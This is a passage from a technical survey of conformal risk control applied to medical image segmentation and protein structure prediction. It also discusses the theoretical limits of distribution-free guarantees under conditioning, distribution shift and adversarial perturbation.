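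The loss is the share of wrong pixels that carry no warning. Averaged over whole images, it can be low even when the warnings miss an entire region of errors, because most errors lie in a thin band along the predicted outline, where a reviewer would look anyway. If an image has 900 wrong pixels along the outline and 100 in a lesion lobe that the mask missed, warnings that cover all the outline errors but none of the lobe give a loss of only 0.1.

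Paul and colleagues address this with two cut-offs:

1. Train five copies of the segmentation network, each without a different fifth of the training images, and let each copy predict the images it hasn't seen. This gives realistic mistakes to learn from.
2. Train another network on those predictions to estimate, for each pixel, the probability that the mask is wrong.
3. Split every image into a band within five pixels of the predicted outline and everything else. The split uses only the prediction, so it is available for new images.
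4. Run conformal risk control separately in each part, using only calibration images that have errors there.

They tested this on photographs of skin lesions and on breast ultrasound images, with a target of 0.20 in each part. The table compares it with a single cut-off for all pixels, also with a target of 0.20.

| | Skin, one cut-off | Skin, two cut-offs | Breast, one cut-off | Breast, two cut-offs |
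|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors without a warning | 18.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| Errors near the outline without a warning | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Errors elsewhere without a warning | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Share of the image under warning | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |

The single cut-off met its target on both datasets by warning about more of the errors near the outline than necessary, but it left about a third of the errors far from the outline without a warning. On the skin images, it warned about pixels with an estimated error probability of at least 0.215, while the two separate cut-offs were 0.26 near the outline and 0.12 elsewhere.

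The 20.9 per cent is slightly above the target, but it comes from only 52 test images with distant errors, and the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. When Paul and colleagues reshuffled the calibration and test images 500 times, the mean was 19.3 per cent. The theorem also needs the images to be independent, which can't be checked for the breast images because the dataset doesn't say which ones come from the same patient.

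The larger warned area explains only part of the improvement. Paul and colleagues also put warnings on the same number of pixels in each image as the two cut-offs did, but chose those with the highest estimated risk. This left 28 per cent of the distant errors without a warning on the skin images and 26 per cent on the breast images. Most of the gain on the skin images therefore came from where the warnings were placed.

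The extra warnings are also spread unevenly across images. On one breast image in twenty they cover more than 38 per cent of the picture, and inspecting that much may be no better than redrawing the mask. The results also depend on the quality of the error estimates. When Paul and colleagues used the uncertainty of a segmentation network trained to predict its own errors, two cut-offs brought the distant errors close to the target again, but the warnings covered 17 per cent of the skin images instead of 11 and 28 per cent of the breast images instead of 20.

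Two cut-offs still don't adjust to the difficulty of each image. Across thirds of the skin images, sorted by predicted number of errors, the share of distant errors without a warning ranged from 13 to 23 per cent. Giving each image warnings in proportion to that prediction narrowed the range to 17–21 per cent and slightly reduced the warned area. It didn't help on the breast images, because the network underestimates errors most where there are many. In the worst tenth of the breast images, it typically predicted less than half of the true number.

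The cut-offs didn't carry over to another collection of skin images either. In 200 images from the PH² database, which had larger lesions, 26 per cent of distant errors had no warning. Recalibrating on 100 of those images brought the average for the other 100 back below the target.

These results are broken down by distance from the outline, not by lesion size, but the two are related because a small lesion that the network overlooks usually lies away from any predicted outline. Paul and colleagues also counted the missed pieces of lesion that were at least 25 pixels. One cut-off flagged 72 per cent of them on the skin images and 61 per cent on the breast images, and two cut-offs flagged 82 and 76 per cent. A piece counted as flagged if a tenth of its pixels carried a warning. This is a lenient standard, and the guarantee doesn't cover these counts.

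The network predicted no lesion on three of the 81 breast images that contained one. Widening the outline could not have helped on those images, but the error network can still place a warning. Lowering a cut-off on the segmentation scores has a similar limit. Paul and colleagues cite a study of tumours in PET/CT scans in which a single threshold could guarantee a bound on the missed share of tumour volume but not on the number of scans with a missed lesion, because the network scored some lesions too low for any usable threshold to include them.

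## Protein structures: distances, residues and small samples

A predicted protein structure has thousands of parts, as an image mask does, but labelled examples are much scarcer because each one requires a laboratory to determine a protein's shape by experiment. The two main tests of risk control on structures used 35 proteins and 10 proteins for calibration.

### Distances and confidence scores

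A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction computes the position of every residue from the amino acid sequence alone. Distances are usually measured in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring residues are about 4 Å apart.

A table of the distances between all pairs of residues describes a protein's shape without coordinates, except that a shape and its mirror image have the same table. For a chain of 100 residues, the table has 100 rows and 100 columns and contains a distance for each of the 4,950 pairs. The first version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's prediction system, used such a table. For each pair of residues, it produced a histogram with a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 20 Å. The table of histograms is called a distogram.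 AlphaFold2 outputs coordinates and gives each residue a confidence score, the pLDDT.

The pLDDT is an estimate of another score, the lDDT, which compares a prediction with an experimental structure. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains how the lDDT is calculated. For pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure, it finds the shares of distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, then averages the four shares. If the shares are 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent, the lDDT is 70. One part of AlphaFold2 learned during training to predict the lDDT, and it does so for proteins that have no experimental structure. AlphaFold's developers call pLDDT scores of 90 or more very high and scores below 50 very low.

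A pLDDT of 90 doesn't mean that a residue has a 90 per cent chance of being in the right place. *Fold or flop* points out that the score reflects only local accuracy, so two halves of a protein can both score highly even when the angle between them is wrong. On 530 test proteins, *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* found that scores from the public AlphaFold database differed from the true lDDT by 5.16 points on average. The errors go in both directions. *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* warns that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct structure, particularly for regions without a fixed shape and for proteins with few known relatives. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* describes regions that AlphaFold2 probably predicted mostly correctly despite scoring them below 70. Risk control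 can still use the pLDDT, because it needs only a ranking of residues, not a correct scale.

### A set of distances for every pair

Bates and colleagues applied risk-controlling prediction sets to the distograms of the first AlphaFold. For each pair of residues, the set at threshold λ contains every distance with a probability of at least 1 − λ. The prediction set for the whole protein contains every table that takes one allowed distance for each pair. For a protein with m residues, the loss is

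L(y, S) = the smallest value of (1/m²) Σ |yᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ| over all tables s in S,

where y is the table of true distances and the sum runs over all its entries.

Each distance can vary separately, so the loss can be calculated pair by pair. A pair contributes zero if its true distance is allowed, and otherwise contributes the gap between the true distance and the nearest allowed one. If the true distance is 9 Å and the allowed distances run from 9.5 to 12 Å, the gap is 0.5 Å. The loss is the average of these contributions over the table.

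This average can be small even when a region is badly misplaced. For example, the last ten residues of a 100-residue protein could be in the wrong place, so that only their distances to the other 90 miss the allowed range, each by 10 Å. These distances fill 1,800 of the table's 10,000 entries, so the loss is 1.8 Å, which is within the 2 Å limit that Bates and colleagues chose.

Bates and colleagues used data from CASP-13, the 2018 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories haven't yet published. DeepMind had released distograms for 71 of the proteins. They calibrated on 35 and tested on the other 36, with α = 2 Å and δ = 0.1, and repeated this for many random splits. DeepMind hadn't released the code that prepared its data, so Bates and colleagues had no matching tables of true distances. Instead, they sampled one "true" table for each protein from its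 distogram.

AlphaFold's probabilities were thus correct by construction, so the experiment doesn't show how large the sets would be for real structures. The sampling also made the task easier in two other ways.

- All the sampled distances lie between 2 and 20 Å. In a real protein, two residues may be 50 Å apart, and then even the set with all 64 distances misses by 30 Å. The largest set would no longer be safe, which the method requires.
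- If the draws for different pairs were independent, their errors would largely average out over the thousands of pairs in a protein. Real errors go together, since one misplaced region changes thousands of distances at once, so real losses would vary much more from protein to protein.

The guarantee was also weaker than in the other experiments, because a loss without an upper limit rules out the usual finite-sample bounds. The sampled distances do limit the loss to 18 Å, as long as every pair has at least one allowed distance, but 35 proteins are few for such a wide range. To guarantee a risk of 2 Å, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound would require an average calibration loss of at most about 0.3 Å. Conformal risk control, which controls the risk only on average, would allow 1.54 Å.

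Bates and colleagues called the exact bounds "hopelessly conservative" here and used the normal approximation, which has no finite-sample guarantee. It requires

average calibration loss + 1.28 × (standard deviation of the losses) / √n < α.

If the standard deviation were 0.5 Å, the margin for 35 proteins would be only 0.11 Å. Bates and colleagues report that the approximation "nearly controls the risk" and find its performance on such a small sample encouraging. In their simulations, though, it failed badly when losses were usually small and occasionally huge, as they would be for a system that gets most proteins right but sometimes misplaces half of one.

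### Distances that cannot occur together

A distogram has a separate histogram for each pair, with no information about which distances can occur together. Take three residues, A, B and C, with these allowed distances:

| Pair | Allowed distances (Å) |
|---|---|
| A and B | 5, 6, 7 |
| B and C | 5, 6, 7 |
| A and C | 9, 10, 11, 12 |

Each row is reasonable, and the combination 6, 6 and 10 forms a triangle. The combination 5, 5 and 12 is impossible because two points that are each 5 Å from B can be at most 10 Å apart. Four of the 36 combinations in the set break this rule, the triangle inequality.

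The loss doesn't account for this problem, because it measures the distance to the nearest table in the set, whether or not that table is possible. Suppose a higher cut-off leaves only the table with distances 5, 5 and 11 Å, and the true distances are 6, 6 and 11 Å. Each of the two short distances is off by 1 Å and appears twice among the table's nine entries, so the loss is 4/9, or 0.44 Å. This is far below the limit of 2 Å, although the set contains no possible structure.

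In longer chains, distances can satisfy the triangle inequality for every three residues and still be impossible in three dimensions. For example, five residues can't all be 8 Å from each other, because at most four points can be equally far apart there.

Removing the impossible tables before calibration would keep the sets nested, so the guarantee would still hold. This would not change λ under ordinary coverage, because the true table is always possible, but it could raise λ under the distance loss, because the table in the set nearest the true one might be removed. It would also make the loss much harder to compute, since the distances could no longer vary separately.

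### Ten real proteins and a thousand predicted ones

We can avoid impossible combinations by keeping the single structure that AlphaFold2 predicts and withholding the parts that are likely to be wrong. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, withhold every residue whose pLDDT is below a threshold λ and accept the rest. A residue's error is the average difference between its predicted and true distances to all the residues in the protein. The loss is

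(accepted residues with an error above 3 Å) / (all residues in the protein).

Raising λ can only reduce the number of accepted residues, so the loss is monotone, and it is 0 when the method withholds everything.

Bashari and colleagues used 38 proteins from CASP-14, the 2020 contest, with ten for calibration and 28 for testing. At α = 0.05, conformal risk control normally needs at least 19 calibration examples. They could use ten because they set the upper bound B to 0.5 instead of 1, assuming that AlphaFold2 never gets more than half of a protein's residues wrong by over 3 Å. The ten losses may then sum to at most 11 × 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.05. A single protein with 5 per cent of its residues accepted and wrong reaches that limit, so the threshold is usually very high.

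To get more data, Bashari and colleagues collected predicted structures for up to 1,000 proteins related to the ten in the calibration set. AlphaFold2 already searches for related sequences when it makes a prediction, and the public database contains predicted structures for many of them. The related proteins have no experimental structures to compare with, so AlphaFold2's own error estimates replaced the true errors.

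The method computes three thresholds, one from the real proteins at a risk level of 5 per cent, one from the real proteins at 10 per cent, and one from the real and synthetic proteins together at 5 per cent. It uses the median of the three. If the thresholds are 95, 80 and 88, for example, it withholds residues that score below 88. If the third threshold were 60 instead, it would use 80. The chosen threshold is never below the one computed from the real proteins at 10 per cent, so, because the loss is monotone, the risk is at most 10 per cent however bad the synthetic data are. If the synthetic proteins closely resemble the real ones, the risk stays near 5 per cent.

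| Protein | Withheld, real data only | Withheld, with synthetic data | Loss with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1029 | 100% | 85.6% | about 7% |
| T1078 | about 91% | about 48% | 0% |

On T1078, which AlphaFold2 predicts accurately, the synthetic data recovered a large part of the structure with no drawback. On T1029 the gain is doubtful. The method accepted 14.4 per cent of the protein's residues, and about half of those were wrong. The guarantee permits this because the loss is the number of wrong accepted residues divided by all the residues, which here is about 7 per cent. A biologist would probably prefer to limit the share of accepted residues that are wrong, but that share, like the false discovery rate of a mask, can rise as λ grows. The 10 per cent ceiling applies to the average loss over proteins, so a 7 per cent loss on one protein does not show whether the method meets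 it.

Some of the errors on T1029 may lie in the experimental structure. It came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which infers distances between atoms from their magnetic signals. The CASP organisers found signs of inaccuracy in the structure and revised it using a corrected list of signals, as described in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. According to *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, the revised structure is very similar to AlphaFold2's prediction. Bashari and colleagues don't state which version they used. If they used the original, some of the accepted residues counted as wrong were right.

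The guarantee depends on the bound of 0.5, which has to hold for every protein the method might be applied to, including those with few known relatives, on which AlphaFold2 is less reliable. Bashari and colleagues justify the bound only by AlphaFold2's general accuracy. They also discarded every synthetic protein for which AlphaFold2 estimated that more than half of the residues were off by over 3 Å, so the synthetic data satisfy the bound by design and provide no evidence for it.

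With B = 0.5, the losses may sum to 11α − 0.5, which equals 11(α + 0.5/11) − 1. Using 0.5 when the loss can reach 1 is therefore equivalent to using the correct rule with a target 4.5 percentage points higher, so at a 10 per cent target the ceiling is 14.5 per cent.

### Whether residues can count as separate examples

Ten proteins may contain several thousand residues, so treating each residue as a calibration example gives a much larger sample. *CalPro* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) does this. Its neural network takes AlphaFold's output, together with predictions of which regions are flexible or have no fixed shape, and estimates each residue's error in ångströms. The score is the absolute difference between the estimated and true error. The method pools the scores of all calibration residues, finds the usual quantile q, and returns an interval that extends q on either side of the estimate.

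Like pixels from different images, residues from different proteins are not exchangeable. If a network misplaces a whole section of a protein, hundreds of residues have large errors together. Shihab and colleagues tried calibration sets of up to 4,000 examples, but their data contain only 1,000 experimental structures, 200 of them for calibration, so they must have been counting residues. The exact coverage they claim doesn't follow for such a sample, and their theorem about changes in the data doesn't apply because it assumes independent calibration examples. They acknowledge that they treat residues as conditionally independent and give no joint guarantee.

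Using one loss per protein would fix this. The loss would be the share of the protein's residues whose true error falls outside the interval. This share lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the intervals widen, so conformal risk control applies, with each protein as one example.

In the reported results, CalPro's intervals covered 90.1 per cent of residues in new structures from X-ray crystallography, against a target of 90 per cent. After training on X-ray structures, its intervals covered 86.2 per cent of residues in structures from cryo-electron microscopy, compared with 80.6 per cent for a plain conformal method.

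But the paper has several inconsistencies. Its formula gives every residue an interval of the same width, 2q, yet it reports narrower intervals in stable regions. It also reports that predictions of how drug molecules bind succeeded in 74.8 per cent of cases when only proteins with narrow intervals were kept, against 52.3 per cent without the filter. A filter on width can't separate proteins whose intervals are all equally wide, so these results must come from some other formula. Shihab and colleagues also claim that CalPro copes with misleading information about flexibility, but the table for that test has "TODO" in place of numbers. Another table lists the plain conformal method's 80.6 per cent as a drop of 13.4 points from 90, when the drop is 9.4. Until a corrected version appears, these results are weak evidence that the method works.

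### Searching for proteins with the same function

Biologists often want to know what a protein does rather than its exact shape, so they search a database for similar proteins whose function is known. *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* (Boger, Chithrananda and colleagues, 2025) calibrates such searches. A model scores the similarity between the new protein and each protein in the database, and the search returns those that score above a cut-off. For one model, Protein-Vec, nearly all scores lie between 0.9995 and 1, so a user can't choose a sensible cut-off by looking at them.

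For enzymes, the loss uses the standard classification, which gives each enzyme four numbers, ordered from its broad class to its specific reaction. The table shows the loss when the query is methionine synthase (2.1.1.13).

| Retrieved enzyme | Number | First mismatch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methionine synthase | 2.1.1.13 | none | 0 |
| Methionine S-methyltransferase | 2.1.1.12 | serial number | 1 |
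| Ornithine carbamoyltransferase | 2.1.3.3 | sub-subclass | 2 |
| Hexokinase | 2.7.1.1 | subclass | 3 |
| Trypsin | 3.4.21.4 | class | 4 |

A set's loss is the largest loss among its members. Raising the similarity cut-off can only remove members, so it can't increase the loss, and conformal risk control applies. The cautious answer here is a shorter list, possibly an empty one, whereas with the tree loss for photographs it was a broader category. Boger and colleagues tested CLEAN, an existing enzyme classifier, on part of an antibody, which is not an enzyme. CLEAN's own two selection rules still returned enzyme labels, but the calibrated cut-off returned none.

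If the average loss is at most α, a loss of c or more can occur in at most a fraction α/c of searches. Returning an enzyme from the wrong class has a loss of 4, so with α = 1 this could still happen in up to a quarter of searches. Boger and colleagues suggest that users who care about these mistakes could raise their loss to 100. The same α would then limit them to 1 per cent of searches, but the calibration set would need at least 99 proteins.

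Boger and colleagues calibrated on 300 enzymes and tested on 138 in each of 100 random splits. The average loss was 0.977 for a limit of 1 and 1.980 for a limit of 2. They also compared the calibrated cut-off with CLEAN's own two rules, using the F1 score computed on labels instead of words. On new enzymes from the calibration dataset, the calibrated cut-off scored 57.7 per cent, against 51.0 and 52.0 for CLEAN's rules. On a harder dataset it scored 49.6 per cent, against 49.5 and 47.8. The guarantee doesn't cover the harder dataset, because its enzymes came from a different collection than the calibration enzymes.

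Boger and colleagues searched for matches to the genes of unknown function in a synthetic bacterium with a minimal genome. They used Learn then Test to limit the false discovery rate to 10 per cent, because that rate isn't monotone. The search found matches for 39.6 per cent of these genes. But the calibration proteins all had known functions, whereas standard search programs had found no characterised relatives for these genes, so they are probably harder to match. To check exchangeability, they compared proteins that entered the database in two successive periods and found almost the same distribution of losses. Both groups had known functions, so the check doesn't show that the limit holds for genes of unknown function.

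Boger and colleagues also tested a guarantee on a task they had not calibrated it for. DALI, a program that compares protein shapes in detail, took about a day to compare 73 proteins with a database of 2.3 million, while Protein-Vec took about 30 seconds. They therefore used Protein-Vec to discard unpromising candidates before running DALI. They chose the cut-off to miss at most 1 per cent of proteins in the same family, then used it to search for DALI's strongest matches instead. The filter removed 31.5 per cent of the database but missed an average of 18.2 per cent of those matches, and 71 per cent for the worst query. Boger and colleagues expect that calibrating on DALI's own scores would lower the miss rate, because the calibration examples would then match the task.

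## What methods free of distributional assumptions cannot promise

Better calibration examples could fix the protein filter, but a guarantee that assumes almost nothing about the data has other limits that no calibration examples can remove.

### Why no useful guarantee covers every single input

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Conformal prediction can supply ranges that are right for 95 per cent of all patients, but each patient would rather have a range that is right 95 per cent of the time for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

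Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that a method can guarantee coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution, only by returning useless sets. In species identification, for example, this guarantee would require the sets to contain the true species with probability at least 0.9 for every single photograph.

1. Choose any wrong label, say "penguin".
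2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one in a single respect: photographs almost identical to this one always show penguins. The guarantee holds there too, so in that world the set for this photograph contains "penguin" with probability at least 0.9.
3. The calibration set almost never includes a photograph that similar, so the calibration data look the same in both worlds. The method therefore returns the same set in both, and in the real world, too, the set contains "penguin" with a probability of about 0.9.

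The same holds for every other label, so the set contains on average about 90 per cent of all labels. If the answer is a number, the range is infinitely long with probability at least 0.9. Vovk notes that a trivial method meets the condition by ignoring the photograph and returning every label with probability 0.9 and no labels otherwise.

The argument fails for inputs that repeat. A form with three yes-or-no questions has only eight possible sets of answers, so a user can calibrate on earlier forms with the same answers. Photographs almost never repeat. If photographs similar enough to this one make up a millionth of the total, at most one in a thousand calibration sets of 1,000 examples includes any of them. The probability for "penguin" is then still at least 0.899. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility from limits on the power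 of statistical tests.

Vovk states the result for coverage, but the argument works for any loss with an upper bound. In the second world, the true answer near the chosen input can be anything, so the set's expected loss must be at most α for every possible answer, including absurd ones. The table shows what this requires at α = 0.1 for some of the losses in earlier sections.

| Loss | A possible truth that forces the result | What the method must return for every image |
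|---|---|---|
| Missed share of the tumour | A tumour of one pixel, anywhere | Each pixel with probability at least 0.9 |
| Healthy share of the mask | No tumour | An empty mask with probability at least 0.9 |
| Steps from the true label in a tree 14 levels deep | A label on a distant branch | A category within 1.4 steps, on average, of an ancestor of any label |

### Groups of inputs

A weaker goal is a guarantee for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. At 95 per cent coverage overall, the ranges are wrong for 5 per cent of patients. If all of these patients belonged to one tenth of the population, half of the ranges in that group would be wrong. To keep errors at or below 5 per cent in any such group, the user needs 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group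 of that size.

The first half of this reasoning also applies to graded losses, but the proof that no method can do much better applies only to coverage. Keeping the average missed share at or below 0.01 overall guarantees that it is at most 0.1 in any tenth of the images. On the ADE20K scenes, lowering the limit from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplied the number of labels per pixel by six.

Naming the groups before calibration makes the problem much easier, because the user can choose a separate threshold for each. Vovk tried this on 4,601 messages, some of them spam, with 999 for calibration and a target error rate of 5 per cent. With a single threshold, the sets missed the correct label for 9.1 per cent of the spam and 3.6 per cent of the ordinary mail, averaged over eight runs. With separate thresholds for spam and ordinary mail, the rates were 5.2 and 5.1 per cent.

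Calibrating a separate threshold for every combination of patient traits takes a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as diabetes and smoking, give 1,024 combinations. At α = 0.1 each combination needs at least nine calibration images, or 9,216 in total. Aldirawi and Guo instead calibrate once for all diabetics, once for all smokers and so on. A diabetic who smokes gets the union of the two sets, which for masks made with a cut-off means using the larger of the two thresholds. Because the loss is monotone, the guarantee holds for diabetics as a group and for smokers as a group.

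It doesn't hold for diabetic smokers as a separate group. The union can also be larger than either guarantee requires, so Aldirawi and Guo tested a second method that calibrates the combined set directly. This method produced smaller sets in some experiments and larger ones in others.

A user can even name infinitely many groups, if the collection is simple enough. For example, each group could contain everyone whose measurements lie within some distance of a given patient's. Barber and colleagues measure a collection's complexity by the largest number of points from which it can pick out every possible subset. For the groups in this example, that number is d + 1, where d is the number of measurements per patient. If the number is far smaller than the number of calibration examples in the smallest group, the ranges can come close to the best ones of their kind. If it is 2n + 2 or more, no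 method that is valid for all exchangeable data can improve on the inefficient solution above.

For images, the feasibility of such groups therefore depends on the choice of measurements. A grey image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 measurements, so groups of images that are similar pixel by pixel are infeasible with 32,767 or fewer calibration images. Groups based on ten summary numbers per image need far fewer calibration images.

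### Thresholds that adapt to the input

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès combined these ideas for coverage in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), and Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, extended them to monotone losses. The user chooses a class of functions f of the input. The guarantee is that, for every f in the class that is never negative,

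E[f(X) × (L − α)] ≤ 0,

where X is the new input and L its loss. If f is 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary guarantee. If f is 1 for images from one hospital and 0 for all others, it bounds the risk at that hospital, and the groups may overlap. If f takes values in between, it bounds the risk after a shift that makes images with a high f more common.

The threshold λ(x) is a function from the class. The method chooses it so that f(x) × (loss − α), averaged over the calibration images and the new one, is zero for every f in the class. The average uses a loss of 1 for the new image. If the class has one function for each of two hospitals, λ(x) is a separate threshold for each hospital.

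Few users know which functions to choose for images, so Blot and colleagues trained a network to predict, for each image, the highest cut-off that would still catch enough of the object. The network's last layer represents an image as 1,024 numbers, and λ(x) is a weighted sum of them. They tested the method on polyps and on photographs of fires over 100 random splits, aiming to catch 90 per cent of the true pixels.

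| Data | True pixels caught, adaptive threshold | Returned pixels that are correct, one threshold | Returned pixels that are correct, adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 90.6% | 39.5% | 45.7% |
| Fires | 89.8% | 36.3% | 40.3% |

The masks became more precise at about the same recall. On the polyp images, the cut-off tended to be higher when the image was easier for the network (correlation 0.41), so it adapted to difficulty, but only partly.

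The guarantee for the whole class is less convincing on the polyps because the 798 images for calibration and testing together were fewer than the 1,024 weights. Some combination of each image's 1,024 numbers will therefore usually be zero on every calibration image but not on the new one, so the calibration data put no limit on the new image's threshold. A penalty on complicated threshold functions prevents this, but it adds a term to the bound. For the fires, Blot and colleagues had 3,432 calibration images and first compressed the 1,024 numbers to fewer.

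Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, change the order in which pixels enter the mask, adding the most likely ones until they hold a given share of the image's total predicted probability. If the probabilities are right, a mask with 90 per cent of the total catches about 90 per cent of the polyp on any image. PraNet's probabilities aren't right, so Luo and Zhou first correct them on separate images. Their best version also groups the images by total predicted probability and calibrates each group separately.

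On polyp images with a target of 90 per cent, the average gap between the share of the polyp caught and the target fell from 15.7 percentage points with one threshold to 10.1 with the other method. This gap is a poor measure on its own, because a method that returned the whole image every time would have a gap of exactly 10 points. The fall in the standard deviation of the share caught across images, from 25 to 16 points, is stronger evidence, since the average share was about 90 per cent with both methods.

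Marcondes e Resende and colleagues give every image the same estimated loss and report the lowest average risk in the worst group on all eight of their datasets, three simulated and five real. How close the risk on a single image comes to the target depends on these estimates, which reintroduce assumptions about the distribution.

### Losses without an upper limit

Suppose a threshold gives a loss of 0 on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000 and a loss of 1,000,000 on the remaining one. The risk is 100, but about nine in ten calibration sets of 1,000 examples contain only zeros. Those sets are identical to sets from a distribution whose loss is always 0, so any method that accepts the threshold for that distribution also accepts it when given one of these sets. Barber and colleagues note that statisticians have known since a 1956 paper by Bahadur and Savage that data alone can't settle many questions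 about an unrestricted distribution.

Aldirawi and Guo argue that the smallest usable calibration set grows in proportion to the largest possible loss B, so if the loss has no upper bound, no calibration set is large enough. With the 35 proteins and 2 Å limit of the AlphaFold experiment, a possible loss of just over 72 Å would force the largest prediction set.

The user can cap the loss. With a cap of 20 Å, nine proteins are enough for a limit of 2 Å, but a structure wrong by 200 Å then counts the same as one wrong by 20 Å. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026), a paper on control engineering, raises the same objection and adds that choosing the cap is tedious. It discusses the alternative of assuming that large losses are as rare as under a bell curve of known width. That width must be large enough for the worst controller under consideration, which makes the bound loose.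 For prediction sets, it would have to be large enough for the worst threshold.

A third option is a loss that equals 1 when the error exceeds a tolerance, such as 2 Å, and 0 otherwise. B is then 1 however large the error gets.

### When future data differ from the calibration data

The weighted rule in the two-camera example corrects for a known change in the inputs. If someone shuffled the calibration images together with the new one, the probability that any given image was the new one would be proportional to its weight. The new image's expected loss is therefore a weighted average instead of a plain one.

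The correction works only for kinds of images that the calibration set contains in reasonable numbers. Suppose a new camera took one of 100 calibration images but will take half of all future ones. Its images get a weight of 50, and the weights of the calibration images sum to 100. For a new image from this camera, the imaginary worst loss makes up 50/150 of the weighted average, which is above α = 0.1, so the rule returns the whole image. To return anything smaller, the calibration weights would have to sum to at least 450, which takes about 450 calibration images. If the camera took none of the calibration images, no finite weight exists.

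When the weights are unknown but unlabelled images from the new source are available, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old images from new ones and using its estimated odds that an image is new as that image's weight. Because the new images are unlabelled, this method can't detect a change in labelling, such as new annotators drawing wider outlines.

When the shift is unknown, the bound that adds up the total variation distances of all the calibration examples soon becomes uninformative. With B = 1 and 1,000 examples, each at a distance of 0.001, the bound is 1 + α, which is above the largest possible loss. Adding calibration data loosens the bound even if the shift stays the same.

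The bound is much tighter if all the calibration examples come from one distribution. The threshold depends only on those examples, so a new example from the same distribution would have an expected loss of at most α. Drawing the new example from a distribution 0.001 away instead changes its expected loss by at most 0.001 × B, so the risk is at most α + 0.001 × B.

If the calibration examples are independent but come from different distributions, we can swap the new example with each calibration example. Each swap changes the joint distribution by at most twice the distance between the two examples' distributions, and the proof of conformal risk control averages over all n+1 positions. The risk is therefore at most α plus 2B times the average distance. The published bound uses the sum of the distances instead of the average.

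This version shows how to handle gradual change. Suppose a hospital has 100 images from each of the last ten years, and their distance from today's images grows by 0.01 with each year of age, from 0.01 to 0.10. Calibrating on all 1,000 images limits the excess to 0.11, while using only the last two years limits it to 0.03. With 200 images, the usual finite-sample correction lowers the allowed average loss by only 0.0045. Aldirawi and colleagues point to work by Farinhas and colleagues (2023) that weights the examples instead of making a sharp cut, so recent ones can count for more.

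In practice nobody knows these distances, and they can be misleadingly large. If a new camera leaves a faint mark on every image, the old and new images are perfectly distinguishable and the distance is 1, the maximum, even if the network's masks hardly change. The bounds describe how sensitive the guarantee is to a shift, but a hospital has to label some new images to find out whether the guarantee still holds.

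### Inputs that an attacker alters

Someone who changes an image to mislead the network also breaks exchangeability, since nobody attacked the calibration images. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle this by calibrating on the worst case. The user fixes a set of allowed changes, for example any change of at most ε to each pixel value, and replaces each calibration loss by the largest loss that any allowed change can cause:

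L̃ᵢ(λ) = max of L(Xᵢ + γ, Yᵢ) over all allowed changes γ.

The largest of several monotone losses is also monotone and has the same upper bound, so the usual rule applies. This rule keeps the average worst-case loss at or below α, even if the attacker knows λ, as long as each change stays within the allowed set.

The largest loss can be hard to find. For a short list of changes, such as 20 combinations of brightness and rotation, the network runs 20 times on each calibration image. But if every colour value of a 256 by 256 image can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of altered images has more than 90,000 digits. A search can instead follow the network's gradients to look for the worst one. With 1,000 calibration images, 100 search steps and 20 thresholds, that takes two million steps, each of which runs the network forwards and backwards. The ordinary rule takes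 1,000 runs.

The search may also miss the worst change. If it does, the calibration losses are too low, λ is too small, and the guarantee doesn't hold against an attacker who finds a worse change. When the loss is the share of tumour pixels missed, a safe alternative is to compute a lower limit on each pixel's score under all allowed changes, and count a tumour pixel as missed if its limit falls below the cut-off. This never understates the loss, so the guarantee holds, but loose limits lead to large masks.

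An attacker might instead tamper with the calibration data. If at most k of the n examples are altered and the loss is at most B, adding kB to the sum of the losses restores the guarantee, because altering an example can lower the sum by at most B. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.1, B = 1 and k = 10, the largest average calibration loss that the rule allows falls from 0.099 to 0.089.

### Which parts are missing and whether the rest fit together

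A bound on the share of a tumour that a mask misses does not restrict where the missed pixels are. If the mask misses a tenth of the tumour, that tenth could be a thin rim or the part that touches an artery.

Any region can have its own guarantee if the user names it beforehand and can define a loss for it. Paul and colleagues did this for errors near the outline and errors further away. Another of their losses is the share of sizeable pieces of error in which the warnings cover less than a chosen fraction of the piece. This loss never rises as the warnings grow, so conformal risk control can bound it.

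Limiting the missed share of a tumour in every possible region isn't practical. If the loss is the largest missed share over all regions of the tumour, including single pixels, it is 1 whenever any pixel is missed and 0 otherwise. This is the same as the loss for full coverage, so the prediction sets have to be larger. The guarantee is practical only for groups chosen in advance, whether they are groups of pixels within an image or patients in a population.

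The guarantee also does not ensure that the returned parts form a possible object, because the method applies its cut-off to each pixel separately. If an artery on a scan is 400 pixels long and 5 wide, a mask with a 3-pixel gap along its length misses 15 of the 2,000 pixels. The loss is only 0.0075, but the mask shows a severed artery. Similarly, a set of protein distances can have a small loss even if no possible structure fits it.

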